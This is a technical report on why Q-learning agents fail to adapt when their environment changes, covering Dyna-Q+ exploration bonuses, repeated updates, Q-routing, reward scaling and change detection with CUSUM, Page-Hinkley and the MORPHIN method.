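### A bonus for long-untried actions

Dyna-Q+ gives the agent a reason to make that trip. It records how many time steps τ have passed since the agent last tried each action in each state. During planning, it treats a simulated step with reward r as if the reward were

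r + κ√τ

where κ is a small constant. The longer the agent neglects an action, the more attractive the action becomes, until the agent tries it and τ returns to zero. Dyna-Q+ also lets the agent plan with actions it has never tried, assuming at first that they lead back to the same state with no reward.

In the two-route example, the bonuses for the three steps of the right corridor add up to (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)κ√τ = 2.71κ√τ at the start cell. If κ = 0.1 and the agent plans enough for these bonuses to spread through the table, their total must exceed the original gap of 4.05 plus about 0.4 to offset the small bonuses on the left route. This takes about 270 steps, so the agent checks the right corridor about every 90 episodes. If the right reward rises at a random moment, the agent tries that corridor after about 45 episodes on average and 90 at most. An ε-greedy agent that gave up the same amount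 of reward to explore would take 90 episodes on average and sometimes much longer.

The advantage is greater when the improvement lies several steps away. The planning updates add up the bonuses along a route, so the agent can plan a long trip to a part of the maze it hasn't visited for a while. Under ε-greedy choice, it would need a series of lucky random moves to make the same trip.

Sutton and Barto pose an exercise on whether the agent must include the bonus in its updates or could add it only when choosing an action. Weatherwax (2005) tried the second version on the shortcut maze and found that it didn't explore enough to find the new path. This is probably because a bonus added this way affects only the choice in the current cell. When the agent is at the start of the maze, the bonus for a distant action doesn't affect its choice, even if that action has gone untested for thousands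 of steps.

The bonus can also reduce the agent's reward while the environment stays the same. During the first 3,000 steps of the shortcut experiment, before the shortcut opened, Dyna-Q+ earned reward at a slightly lower rate than it would have by keeping to the long route. Sutton expects it to eventually earn less reward than plain Dyna-Q in a fixed environment, and he suggests that a second learning process could adjust the bonus to how changeable the environment is. That process would face the original problem, because it would also need some way to learn about changes off the agent's usual route.

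A high starting value can have a similar effect when the agent can see a new option. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Q-learning agents move around graphs whose connections change. When a new connection appears, the agent adds an entry for it with a starting value of 1.0, chosen to encourage the agent to try it. This wouldn't help the agent discover that an existing connection had become better, unless it also reset that connection's value to a high one.

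### Making each rare visit count for more

Because of the policy bias described earlier, an action the agent seldom chooses gets few updates, and each one normally counts for no more than an update to an action it chooses often. Abdallah and Kaisers distinguish this bias from exploring too little, because the bias remains however the agent balances exploration against reward, unless the agent chooses all actions equally often.

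Their remedy, Repeated Update Q-learning, repeats the update in inverse proportion to the action's probability. If the agent had a 5% chance of taking an action, it applies the resulting update 20 times. A single update with a larger step size gives nearly the same result:

1 − (1 − α)^(1/π)

Here π is the agent's probability of choosing the action. With α = 0.1, the step size is 0.88 when π is 5% and 0.105 when π is 95%. An earlier method, Frequency Adjusted Q-learning, divides α by π. For the 5% action, that would give a step size of 2, which overshoots the target, so the method needs a cap. Below a certain probability, the cap brings back the old bias.

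Repeated updates help less in the two-route example than you would expect from these numbers. The start cell has a rare action, but the later cells in the right corridor have only one action each, so π is 1 and their step size stays at 0.1. The new reward still has to propagate through them. The table compares the methods. Its last row assumes that the agent follows each real trip with 20 simulated ones.

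| Method | Right trips before the agent switches | Episodes at ε = 0.1 | Episodes at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step updates, α = 0.1 | 21 | 420 | 4,200 |
| Repeated updates, α = 0.1 | 13 | 260 | 2,600 |
| Three-step updates, α = 0.1 | 4 | 80 | 800 |
| One-step updates, α = 1 | 3 | 60 | 600 |
| Learned model, α = 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 200 |

None of these methods makes the agent go right more often before it has evidence that it should, and none of them works at ε = 0.

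Abdallah and Kaisers tested their method on a problem with a single state, so values did not have to pass from one state to another. The agent chose between two actions with average rewards of 0 and 1. In the versions that changed, these averages swapped every 250 or 500 steps. The rewards had rare but extreme noise. In one setting, the better action gave about 2 on 99% of tries and −100 on the rest, while the worse action gave about −1 on 99% of tries and +100 on the rest. A single reward of −100 could therefore make the agent avoid the better action for a long time.

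With α = 0.01 and swaps every 500 steps, an agent that repeated its updates earned an average of 0.72 per step over 2,000 steps, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary Q-learning agent. With swaps every 250 steps, the averages were 0.62 and 0.55. Choosing at random would earn 0.5, so neither agent did well when the swaps were frequent. With α = 0.1, both agents earned the same amount, which was less than random choice would earn. Without noise, both did best with α = 1, where repeating an update makes no difference.

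The method can make the agent overvalue a neglected action for a long time after a single rare payoff of +100. Suppose the agent values the worse action at 0 and chooses it 5% of the time, with α = 0.01. The repeated update has a step size of 0.18, so one such payoff raises the estimate to about 18, whereas an ordinary update would raise it to 1. The agent now prefers this action and chooses it nearly every time, which reduces its step size to about 0.01. The estimate then takes more than 200 further tries to fall below the other action's value of 1.

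Other tests suggest that the best remedy depends on how noisy the rewards are. In a row of ten cells whose goal moved every 5,000 steps, a version of Dyna-Q earned an average of 1.31 without noise, compared with 0.84 for repeated updates and 0.77 for ordinary Q-learning. When the goal gave a large penalty on 1% of visits, Dyna-Q fell to −0.01, while the other two earned 0.81 and 0.74. Dyna-Q replayed each misleading penalty many times, whereas repeated updates amplify only the results of unlikely actions.

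### Routers that don't return to the shorter route

An early practical example of the problem comes from computer networks. In *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*, Boyan and Littman gave each node in a simulated network a table of estimated delivery times, with an entry for each pair of destination and neighbouring node. A node sent each packet to the neighbour with the lowest estimate for that packet's destination, then updated the entry using the delay it observed and the neighbour's own estimate of the time remaining. This method, Q-routing, is a form of Q-learning in which lower values are better. The nodes did not explore at random.

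On a 36-node network using Q-routing, nodes quickly found new routes when the researchers cut links or increased traffic. When traffic eased again, the nodes adapted much more slowly and never fully returned to the shortest paths. Boyan and Littman attribute this to each node updating only its delivery-time estimate for the neighbour it uses. If its estimate for the best route is too high, the node keeps using a worse route as long as that route's delivery time is below the estimate.

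Choi and Yeung, in *Predictive Q-Routing*, call this the hysteresis problem because the route depends on past as well as present traffic. They reproduced it in a 15-node network. At step 201, one of three sources stopped sending and the other two sent slightly more. This made the shortest path usable again, but the Q-routing nodes kept using their existing routes.

The two-route example behaves the same way if the left reward falls to 0 and later returns to 10. Suppose α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, and the reward recovers just as the agent abandons the left route. The value of going left is then 3.93, slightly below the 4.05 for going right, but the values further along the corridor are much lower. The agent's first exploratory trips therefore lower the value at the start cell to about 2.8 before the restored reward propagates back to it. The agent needs about 22 left trips, or around 440 episodes,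 before it prefers the left route again. The longer the reward stays at 0, the more the agent's occasional visits reduce the old values, and switching back can take up to 540 episodes.

Random exploration is a poor remedy for routers, because misdirected packets add to the queues and slow down other traffic. Boyan and Littman tried "full echo", in which a node asks all its neighbours for their current estimates before each decision. This gives it evidence about routes it isn't using, which a Q-learning agent normally gets only by taking the action. Under light traffic, full echo matched the shortest paths. Under heavy traffic it was worse than basic Q-routing, because the nodes kept switching most of the traffic back and forth between two bottlenecks. Basic Q-routing rarely tried other routes, which kept it from recovering but also kept it stable when the network was busy.

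Choi and Yeung's method instead sends occasional real packets along abandoned routes. Each node records the best delivery time it has ever estimated for a route and how fast the route tends to recover from congestion. It then lowers the estimate for an unused route over time, but never below the recorded best. For example, suppose a congested route has an estimate of 20, a best past estimate of 4 and a recovery rate of 0.5 per step, while the current route takes 10. The node will try the old route again after a little over 20 steps. If the route is slower than the stored estimate, the node reduces the recovery rate by a tenth, so it waits longer before the next attempt.

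In the 15-node network, this method returned to the shortest path when traffic eased. Under sustained heavy traffic, it performed about as well as Q-routing. Like the bonus in Dyna-Q+, it makes an action more attractive the longer the agent goes without trying it. But because the adjusted estimate can't be better than the best one on record, the method helps with routes that recover, not routes that improve for the first time. In the two-route example, it would send the agent back to a left corridor whose reward had returned to 10, but never to a right corridor whose reward had always been 5 and was now 20.

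## When is a reward too weak to overturn a learned action?

An agent that tries the right actions may still keep an old policy if the rewards after a change are too small to alter its choices. In the earlier puzzle experiment, an agent that kept its Q-table never found the new best solution. *Heuristics, Answer Set Programming and Markov Decision Process* attributes this to a lack of negative reward, but the size of the penalties seems not to have been the main problem, given the experiment's numbers. A reward can be too weak relative to the stored values, the noise in them, or the temperature of a softmax rule. An agent can also learn from a difference in reward that is too small for an observer to notice.

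### The Fisherman's Folly experiment

The Fisherman's Folly is a puzzle made of a post with a hole in it, a ring around the post, and a string that runs through the hole. The string has a disk fixed to each end and two spheres that slide along it. The aim is to free the ring. There are 20 actions, each of which passes one object through a hole in one of two directions. For the first 2,000 episodes, the disks fit through the ring but not through the hole in the post. For the remaining 4,000, the researchers switched to the ordinary puzzle, in which the disks fit through the hole in the post but not through the ring. The ordinary puzzle's shortest solution takes five moves.

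A legal move earned −1, an illegal move earned −100 and left the puzzle unchanged, and the move that freed the ring earned +1,000. Both agents used γ = 0.9 and α = 0.2, and could make at most 500 moves per episode. They explored with ε = 0.1 until episode 4,000. ε then fell by 0.01 every 250 episodes until it reached 0.03. The researchers ran each agent 30 times.

Both agents learned the first version of the puzzle within about 150 episodes. After the change, the Q-learning agent that cleared its table found the best solution, while the agent that kept its table settled on a longer one. The difference in the number of moves was statistically significant, but the curves of total reward looked alike.

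The 2021 journal version of *Heuristics, Answer Set Programming and Markov Decision Process* adds a table of learning times. After the change, the table lists 2,213 for the agent that cleared its stored values and "Optimal Policy not found" for the second agent. The 2,213 is probably an episode number counted from the start of the run, which would mean that the first agent needed about 213 episodes to relearn. The journal version repeats the original explanation that the second agent did not receive enough negative reward to overturn its old policy. Neither version tests this explanation by varying the rewards.

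### Were the penalties too small?

The paper doesn't report how long the kept-table agent's final solution was, so suppose it took seven moves. The total reward is then 994, compared with 996 for the five-move solution. These totals are nearly equal, but the agent learns discounted values, which are much further apart:

- five moves: 0.9⁴ × 1,000 − (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³) ≈ 653
- seven moves: 0.9⁶ × 1,000 − (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁵) ≈ 527

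An agent with correct values would therefore prefer the shorter solution by a wide margin. Some of the actual agent's values stayed wrong for 4,000 episodes, and we need to identify which ones.

The outdated values are unlikely to be those on the route the agent was using. By the binomial formula for errors on a path, the first entry of a seven-move route loses all but a thousandth of its error within 100 trips at α = 0.2. If the agent followed this route for most of the 4,000 episodes, the route's value of about 527 was correct, and more negative reward wasn't needed to correct it. In that case, the remaining error must have been in the alternatives, which the agent valued at less than 527 although one of them was worth 653.

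The agent had few chances to correct that error. With 20 actions, it had an ε/20 chance per episode of trying a given alternative at the start of the puzzle, or about 16 expected tries in the 4,000 episodes after the change. If the alternative's entry began at zero and all later entries were already correct, eight tries would have been enough. If all five entries on the new route began at zero, and no other action along it had a higher value, the agent would have needed 33 complete trips, each requiring the right move in every later state as well.

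The paper's explanation holds in one sense. The old route still led to the goal, so its value stayed in the hundreds, and a penalty of 1 per move could never bring it below the value of an untried action. With a penalty of more than about 113 per move, the seven-move route would have had a negative value, and the agent would have switched to actions it still valued at zero. A larger penalty could therefore have helped by making neglected actions look better in comparison, not by correcting the old route's value, which was already accurate.

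Clearing the table has a similar effect. If all entries start at zero and every move brings a negative reward, each action the agent tries soon has a lower value than the untried ones, so the agent searches systematically until it finds the goal. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) gives an example in which only the goal brings a reward, and an ε-greedy agent that starts from zeros needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the task. When the reward is reshaped so that zeros are optimistic but the best policy is unchanged, the number grows only polynomially. In the Fisherman's Folly, zeros are optimistic if the whole table is cleared, but pessimistic if other entries keep their old values of several hundred.

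The agents' tables suggest another possible cause. Before the change, the ordinary Q-learner had 59,509 entries for 3,719 states, or 16 per state. Afterwards it had 87,322 for 4,366 states, or 20 per state. The four extra actions are probably the ways of passing either disk through the post in either direction, which the first version of the puzzle did not allow. If so, the agent that kept its table had no old values for these actions.

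That agent also used logical rules to drop illegal actions from its table. In the published algorithm, it updates the rules for a state only on its first visit there. If the experiment followed this algorithm exactly, the agent may never have gained the new actions in states it already knew, in which case no penalty could have led it to use them. *Answer Set Programming for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Ferreira, Bianchi and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version of the method, in which the agent revises its whole list of actions after a change. It adds actions that have become possible, removes those that have become impossible, and keeps the old values of the rest.

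After the change, the agent that kept its table visited 5,326 states that were new to it, more than the other agent visited in total after clearing its table, so it wasn't just repeating one route. However, dropping illegal moves leads an agent to more new states anyway, and an agent can visit many states without often trying the moves of the best solution.

The same method did well elsewhere with the same α, γ and initial ε. In *A method for the online construction of the set of states* (Ferreira, Bianchi and colleagues, 2017), agents crossed a ten-by-ten grid in which the walls changed after 1,000 and 2,000 episodes. The agent that kept its table showed no drop in reward at either change, while a Q-learner that restarted fell back to its initial level. The agent slipped sideways on 10% of its moves in this test, and on up to 50% in another, so it regularly visited cells beside its usual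 route. In the changing puzzle, every move had a fixed result, and the agent left its route only when it explored. This difference fits the view that rarely trying the alternatives mattered more than weak penalties, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

### Actions that lead back to the same state

A small penalty can be too weak when a change turns a useful action into one that does nothing. Suppose a door has jammed, so that an agent that tries to open it stays where it is and receives −1. The stored value of opening the door is 900, and another action in the same state has a correct value of 500. The evidence for the first update is

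−1 + γ × 900

because the highest value in the next state is the same stale entry. The agent is using the old value as evidence for itself, and only the penalty and the discount factor bring it down.

As long as the action stays greedy, its value after n tries is

Qₙ = L + (Q₀ − L)(1 − α(1 − γ))ⁿ, where L = r/(1 − γ)

Here Q₀ is the stale value, r is the reward for each try, and L is the value of repeating the action forever. Abdallah and Kaisers derive the same formula for repeating an update on an action of this kind. With γ = 1, the value instead changes by αr on each try. The action stops ranking above a rival worth c once

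n ≥ ln[(Q₀ − L)/(c − L)] / −ln(1 − α(1 − γ))

For the jammed door with α = 0.2, this takes the following number of tries:

| Discount factor | Reward of 0 per try | −1 per try | −100 per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 29 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 294 | 256 | 19 |
| 1 | never | 2,000 | 20 |

With γ = 0.9, the penalty of 1 makes almost no difference, because discounting accounts for −90 of the first TD error of −91. With γ = 0.99 the error is −10, and with γ = 1 it is −1, all of it from the penalty. If γ = 1 and the penalty is zero, the TD error is zero and the stale value never changes. An ε-greedy agent would still leave the state now and then, but it would try the door again whenever it came back.

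If trying the door ended the episode with a reward of −1, the stale value would fall below 500 after three tries, whatever the discount factor. The long delays occur because the target for each update includes the stale value.

Loops through several states last longer. Suppose two states each have a stale action valued at 900 that leads to the other state, and an alternative valued at 500. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 per move, the agent goes back and forth for 52 moves before either stale action's value drops below 500. The Fisherman's Folly allows such loops, because an agent can pass an object through a hole and then pass it back. But with γ = 0.9 they would not last for thousands of episodes. An action that had become illegal would fall below its alternative even sooner, because each try brought a penalty of 100.

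Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, describe the general problem that a Q-value may need to move far from its starting value, while each update moves it only a little. Their method therefore spreads each TD error across all the actions in a state, which speeds up learning when the values in a state tend to rise or fall together.

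The method wouldn't help with the jammed door. In its tabular form, each update changes every action's value by a shared amount and the chosen action's value by an extra α times the TD error. The difference between two actions' values therefore changes by the same amount as in ordinary Q-learning with the same error. The shared change would also lower the rival's correct value of 500 along with the stale value.

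Once the door's value has dropped below 500, the rival becomes the best action in the state, and each attempt at the door moves the door's value towards −1 + γ × 500. This correct value is 449 with γ = 0.9, 494 with γ = 0.99 and 499 with γ = 1. A useless action can have nearly the same Q-value as the best one because a Q-value is calculated as if the agent acts well afterwards, and one wasted step reduces the return only slightly.

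In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) propose an update that, when an action leads back to the same state, uses that action's own value instead of the highest value there. The best policy stays the same, but with γ = 0.9 the door's value falls towards −10 instead of settling at 449, which makes the difference between the two actions ten times as large. The agent still makes the first 29 tries, though, because the stale action's own value is the highest while it is greedy, so both updates are the same.

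### Gains smaller than the noise

The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. As with lagging values, errors of up to Λ can change the greedy action only where this gap is at most 2Λ. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) states the same limit. After the environment changes, another action may become better than the one the agent had learned to prefer, but by less than the noise in the agent's estimates.

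With a constant step size, this noise never disappears. *A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) proves that the values in Q-learning then converge to a stable distribution rather than a single point. The proof assumes that the agent updates every entry at each step. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) proves a similar result for an agent that learns from one continuous run, and bounds the remaining variance.

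Khodadadian's formula for the error of a single entry gives a sense of the size. Take two actions whose rewards have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and suppose the agent updates both equally often. The chance that the worse action ranks higher at a given moment is then:

| True gain from the better action | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 16% | 38% | 45% |
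| 0.5σ | under 0.001% | 6% | 27% |
| σ | effectively 0 | 0.1% | 11% |

With a gain of 0.1σ and α = 0.1, the agent prefers the better action only slightly more often than chance. A smaller step size makes this preference more reliable but slows the correction of stale values. For a gain of 0.1σ to be twice the typical error in the difference between the two value estimates, α must be about 0.0025, and a stale entry then takes about 277 updates to lose half of its error. Each halving of the gain makes this delay four times as long. An ε-greedy agent also rarely updates the action it currently ranks lower, which slows correction further.

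Noise also makes Q-learning overestimate values, because the update uses the highest value in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. If the next state has two equally good actions, the overestimate of their maximum is about 0.13σ at α = 0.1 and 0.04σ at α = 0.01. With ten such actions, it is about 0.35σ at α = 0.1. These figures again assume equal sampling and independent noise. *Prelimit Coupling and Steady-State Convergence of Constant-stepsize Nonsmooth Contractive SA* (2024) proves that the lasting bias of Q-learning is in general proportional to √α for small step sizes, which matches the drop from 0.13σ to 0.04σ.

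This bias can hide a real improvement as long as the step size stays constant. Suppose one route leads to a state with ten equally good actions, and another leads to a state with a single action that has become 0.2σ better than any of them. At α = 0.1, the agent will still prefer the first route on average, even after it has tried every action many times.

*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that a small gap limits the harm from a single mistake, but the losses can add up if the agent keeps making the same mistake. For the jammed door with γ = 0.99, the gap is 6, so trying the door once reduces the agent's return by only 6. Trying it forever is worth −100, compared with 500 for the other action, so the total loss is 600. In general, an agent that repeats a mistake at every step can lose up to 1/(1 − γ) times the gap.

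Bellemare and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating brings a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of leading to a permanently bad state. They set the numbers so that abstaining is better by a small amount δ. An error of δ in the estimates can make the agent eat at every opportunity, which lowers its expected discounted return by about 1.8δ when γ = 0.9.

### Gains that are small relative to the temperature

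An agent that chooses actions by softmax can learn the new values perfectly and still hardly change its behaviour. The ratio of its probabilities of choosing two actions is exp(g/τ), where g is the difference between their values and τ is the temperature. If g is much smaller than τ, the agent chooses both about equally often.

In the two-route example, suppose the reward on the right rises from 5 to 12. Going right is now worth 9.72, and going left is still worth 8.1. Once its table is correct, a greedy agent always goes right. With the same table, a softmax agent goes right on 83% of trips at a temperature of 1, but on only 58% at a temperature of 5. It takes the worse route on the other trips even though its values are up to date.

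The problem is worse with many actions. If one of 20 actions is better than each of the others by exactly τ, the agent chooses it 12.5% of the time. The difference must be about 5.1τ for the agent to choose it 90% of the time.

A temperature that is too low for the rewards causes the opposite problem. For the jammed door, the stale value is 400 above its rival, so at a temperature of 1 the agent initially picks the rival with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. It therefore explores even less than an ε-greedy agent with a tiny ε. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) notes that the agent becomes greedy as the temperature approaches zero and chooses uniformly at random as the temperature grows without limit. It also notes that softmax choice does not account for uncertainty in the estimates. An entry last updated thousands of episodes ago has the same influence as one updated a moment ago.

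### Differences that total reward hides

In the Fisherman's Folly, the longer solution barely changed the total reward, so an observer who looked only at the reward curves would have missed the failure. In the seven-move illustration, where reaching the goal earns 1,000 and each move subtracts 1, the two extra moves reduce the total reward by 0.2% but increase the number of moves by 40%.

Exploration makes the difference even harder to see. If half of a Q-learner's random moves are illegal and ε = 0.1, a five-move solution loses about 25 points per episode to illegal moves, with a standard deviation of about 50. Averaging over 30 runs reduces the standard deviation to about 9 points at each episode, which is still several times the two-point difference. The agent that kept its table also dropped illegal moves, so it may have lost less to exploration and could have earned more in total than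 the other agent, even with a longer solution.

The agent itself doesn't have this problem. Q-learning assigns the penalty for an illegal move to that move's own entry, so it doesn't lower the values of the legal moves on the route. Discounting also widens the difference between the two solutions:

| Discount factor | Value of five moves | Value of seven moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 653 | 527 | 126 |
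| 0.99 | 957 | 936 | 21 |
| 1 | 996 | 994 | 2 |

The choice of rewards affects how visible a failure is. Freitas dos Santos, Santos and colleagues (2018), in *Solving a spatial puzzle using Answer Set Programming*, had used the same puzzle without a change of rules, with a penalty of 5 per move and a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. A five-move solution then earns 80 in total and a seven-move solution earns 70, which is 12.5% less.

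### Why multiplying all the rewards changes nothing

It might seem that the agent would have learned better if all the rewards had been ten times as large. For an ε-greedy agent, this makes no difference as long as its starting values are also ten times as large. Multiply every reward and every entry by a positive number c, and the Q-learning update becomes

cQ(s, a) + α [ cr + γ max cQ(s′, a′) − cQ(s, a) ] = c × (the original updated value)

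After the first update, every entry is still c times what it would have been, so the actions keep the same order. With the same random draws, the agent chooses the same action and reaches the same next state. The same reasoning applies to every later update, so the agent takes the same actions throughout and needs the same number of tries to overturn a stale value. Noise in the rewards is also multiplied by c, so the ratio of the action gap to the noise doesn't change.

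This result is stronger than the familiar one about optimal policies. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) proves that multiplying rewards by a positive constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (2015) notes that rescaling a set of Q-values leaves the greedy policy unchanged. Neither fact alone guarantees that two agents will learn in the same way, which also requires scaling the starting values unless they are all zero.

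When an agent keeps its table through a change, the old values become the starting values for new learning. If a designer multiplies the rewards by ten only after the change, an ε-greedy agent behaves exactly as if the rewards had stayed the same and the designer had divided every old value by ten. This can help the agent abandon an old action, but it also weakens the values that are still correct.

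A softmax agent needs its temperature multiplied by the same factor. If the temperature stays at 1 while the rewards and values grow tenfold, the agent behaves as if the temperature had dropped to 0.1. The constant κ in the Dyna-Q+ exploration bonus needs the same adjustment, since the bonus doesn't otherwise grow with the rewards.

Changing only some of the rewards affects the delay, because it changes their ratios. In the jammed-door example with γ = 0.99, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 while leaving the values at 900 and 500 cuts the delay from 256 tries to 19. However, it may also change which policy is best. For instance, a large penalty per move can make an agent take a risky shortcut that it should otherwise avoid.

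Unlike multiplying every reward by a positive constant, adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* also concludes that adding a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but that holds only if the task never ends or every episode has the same length. In the Fisherman's Folly, if episodes had no time limit, adding more than about 112 to every reward would make moving objects back and forth forever more valuable than freeing the ring.

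Adding a constant to every reward can affect learning even where it leaves the best policy unchanged. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that this works like changing the starting values. Subtracting a constant makes the existing entries look optimistic, so the agent explores more, while adding one makes them look pessimistic. In a continuing task with γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers all the true values by 10. An agent that keeps its old table then overestimates every action by an extra 10, and the estimate for each action it tries falls relative to those for the actions it neglects. The agent then has a reason to try the neglected actions again, but it must also relearn the values that were correct before.

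## How can an agent detect that its environment has changed?

A Q-learning agent can correct its table without detecting that the environment has changed, because each update responds only to the latest TD error. If the agent also has a change detector, it can explore more, use a larger step size or discard old values when the detector signals a change, and avoid the drawbacks of doing so while the environment is stable. But the detector has only the data that the agent's own behaviour produces.

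### What the agent can watch

The simplest signal is the episode return, the total reward from one episode. In the two-route example, when the left reward falls from 10 to 0, the return is 10 lower on every left trip from then on. However, changes in individual rewards can cancel out and leave the return the same. If the left corridor gave its reward of 10 on the first move instead of the third, the return would still be 10. The return also drops whenever the agent explores a worse route, so a low return alone is weak evidence of a change.

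TD errors show where the agent's expectations failed. After the left reward disappears, the first error is −10, in the second left cell. With α = 0.1, the errors in that cell then shrink to −9, −8.1 and so on, adding up to −100 over all trips after the change. In general, they add up to the size of the change divided by α, so a larger step size leaves less evidence for a detector to accumulate. TD errors are also large early in learning, even when the environment hasn't changed.

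An agent can instead record the rewards and next states that follow each action. These records don't depend on the table, and the agent can use them to distinguish a change in rewards from a change in dynamics. For this reason, Torrey argues in *Lightweight Adaptation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2011) that agents with a model of the environment are better able to notice changes than agents that store only a policy or Q-values.

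In one of Torrey's methods, a package-delivery agent follows its old model's advice after a change until the same piece of advice has twice wrongly predicted both the next state and the reward. A surprising next state doesn't count against the advice if the reward is as expected. The rule wouldn't detect the drop in the left reward in the two-route example, because only the reward changes there. It works better in the delivery task, where a delivered package disappears. If a delivery fails, the package remains, so the next state differs from the prediction as well as the reward. Torrey's algorithm is also given the time of the change, and uses the rule only to decide whether the old knowledge is still worth following.

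*Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (Da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) presents RL-CD, an early method for detecting the change itself. RL-CD estimates the current environment's rewards and transitions, and uses each new reward or next state to judge whether those estimates still hold. *Minimum-delay Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) returns to the problem and treats the environment as a random sequence of contexts, each with its own rewards and transitions.

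Many changes in rewards or transitions don't affect what the agent should do. *Testing Stationarity And Change Point Detection In Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses stored data to test whether the optimal Q-values, which determine the best action, have changed. The test still needs data on the relevant actions, including those the agent has stopped taking.

### The CUSUM and Page-Hinkley tests

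One low return could be bad luck, but a run of low returns probably isn't. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds up the shortfalls. To detect a fall in return, the agent computes after each episode

W ← max(0, W + μ − x − δ)

where x is the latest return, μ is the average return before any change, and δ is a tolerance. W starts at 0, and the test raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold H. While the environment is stable, the tolerance keeps pulling W back towards zero. If the average return falls by more than δ, W tends to grow. To detect a rise, the agent swaps x and μ.

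The Page-Hinkley test uses the same sum but replaces μ with the running mean of all returns to date, so the designer doesn't have to know the normal return in advance. The table shows both tests applied to a series of ten returns, with δ = 1 and H = 8. The first five returns average 10 and the last five average 6.

| Episode | Return | CUSUM with μ = 10 | Running mean | Page-Hinkley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
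| 1 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 9.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | 8.86 | 4.36 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8.75 | 4.11 |
| 9 | 4 | 12 (alarm) | 8.22 | 7.33 |
| 10 | 6 | – | 8 | 8.33 (alarm) |

In episode 7, for example, CUSUM rises from 2 to 6 (2 + 10 − 5 − 1). It raises the alarm in the fourth episode after the change. Page-Hinkley takes one episode longer because the low returns also lower its baseline. If a change is small, the running mean can adjust fully to it before the sum reaches the threshold.

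A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. With H = 5, CUSUM would have caught the change in episode 7. With H = 0.5, it would have raised a false alarm in episode 3. For normally distributed returns with standard deviation σ, a standard approximation gives the following averages for CUSUM with a tolerance of σ/2 and a fall of σ:

| Threshold | Episodes before a false alarm | Episodes to detect the fall |
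|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 340 | 8 |
| 5σ | 940 | 10 |
| 8σ | 19,000 | 16 |
| 10σ | 140,000 | 20 |

Doubling the threshold from 5σ to 10σ doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. A fairly high threshold is therefore better, unless the environment changes too often for the agent to tolerate the extra delay.

### MORPHIN

The experiment that opened this report, in which a goal moved between opposite corners of a grid, tested MORPHIN, a method de la Rosa and colleagues published in January 2026. MORPHIN is a tabular Q-learner that applies a Page-Hinkley test to its episode returns. When the test signals a change, the agent resets ε to 1, which makes its actions entirely random, and then lets ε decay again. It never clears its table.

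MORPHIN also changes its step size at every update, whether or not there has been an alarm:

α* = α + (α_max − α) / (1 + exp(k − |TD error|))

The step size is close to α for small errors, halfway between α and α_max when the error equals k, and close to α_max for large errors. The experiments used settings such as k = 5. If we also assume α = 0.1 and α_max = 1, then when the left reward in the two-route example falls to 0, the first TD error of −10 gives a step size of 0.99, and the entry drops from 10 to 0.06 in one update. The errors further back along the route are nearly as large, so the agent switches to the right after three left trips instead of 27.

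The step size from this formula depends on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards were a tenth as large, the first error would be −1 and the step size only 0.12. Multiplying the rewards by a constant doesn't affect an ordinary ε-greedy Q-learner, but it does affect MORPHIN, whose settings the researchers chose by trial for each task. The formula also responds to noise as it does to a real change, so a single anomalous reward of −100 would overwrite an accurate entry almost completely.

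On the grid, MORPHIN settled within 300 episodes of each of the first three goal moves. These are the averages over the 1,000 runs:

| | Ordinary Q-learning | MORPHIN |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to settle after the first move | 256 | 136 |
| After the second move | did not settle | 175 |
| After the third move | did not settle | 168 |
| Total steps over 1,500 episodes | 40,684 | 23,292 |

The baseline needed about 1.7 times as many steps as MORPHIN. In a separate 400-episode test, the agents gained a "jump" action after episode 300. MORPHIN treated the new action as a change, explored again and found a shorter path, while the baseline kept using its old one.

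These results don't show which part of MORPHIN helped. Renewed exploration alone might account for much of the difference, since the baseline's exploration had permanently decayed. De la Rosa and colleagues credit the preserved table with speeding up relearning, and show that it still held high values for both goals at the end. But MORPHIN took longer to settle after the second move than after the first, even though the second move returned the goal to its original corner.

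The detector's settings determine which changes it can detect. One setting in the experiments was δ = 0.5 and H = 300. After 300 episodes with a steady return, a fall of 100 would set off the alarm in the fourth episode, and a fall of 5 would take 76 episodes. A fall of 1 would never set it off, because the sum would reach only about 58 before the running mean adjusted to the lower return.

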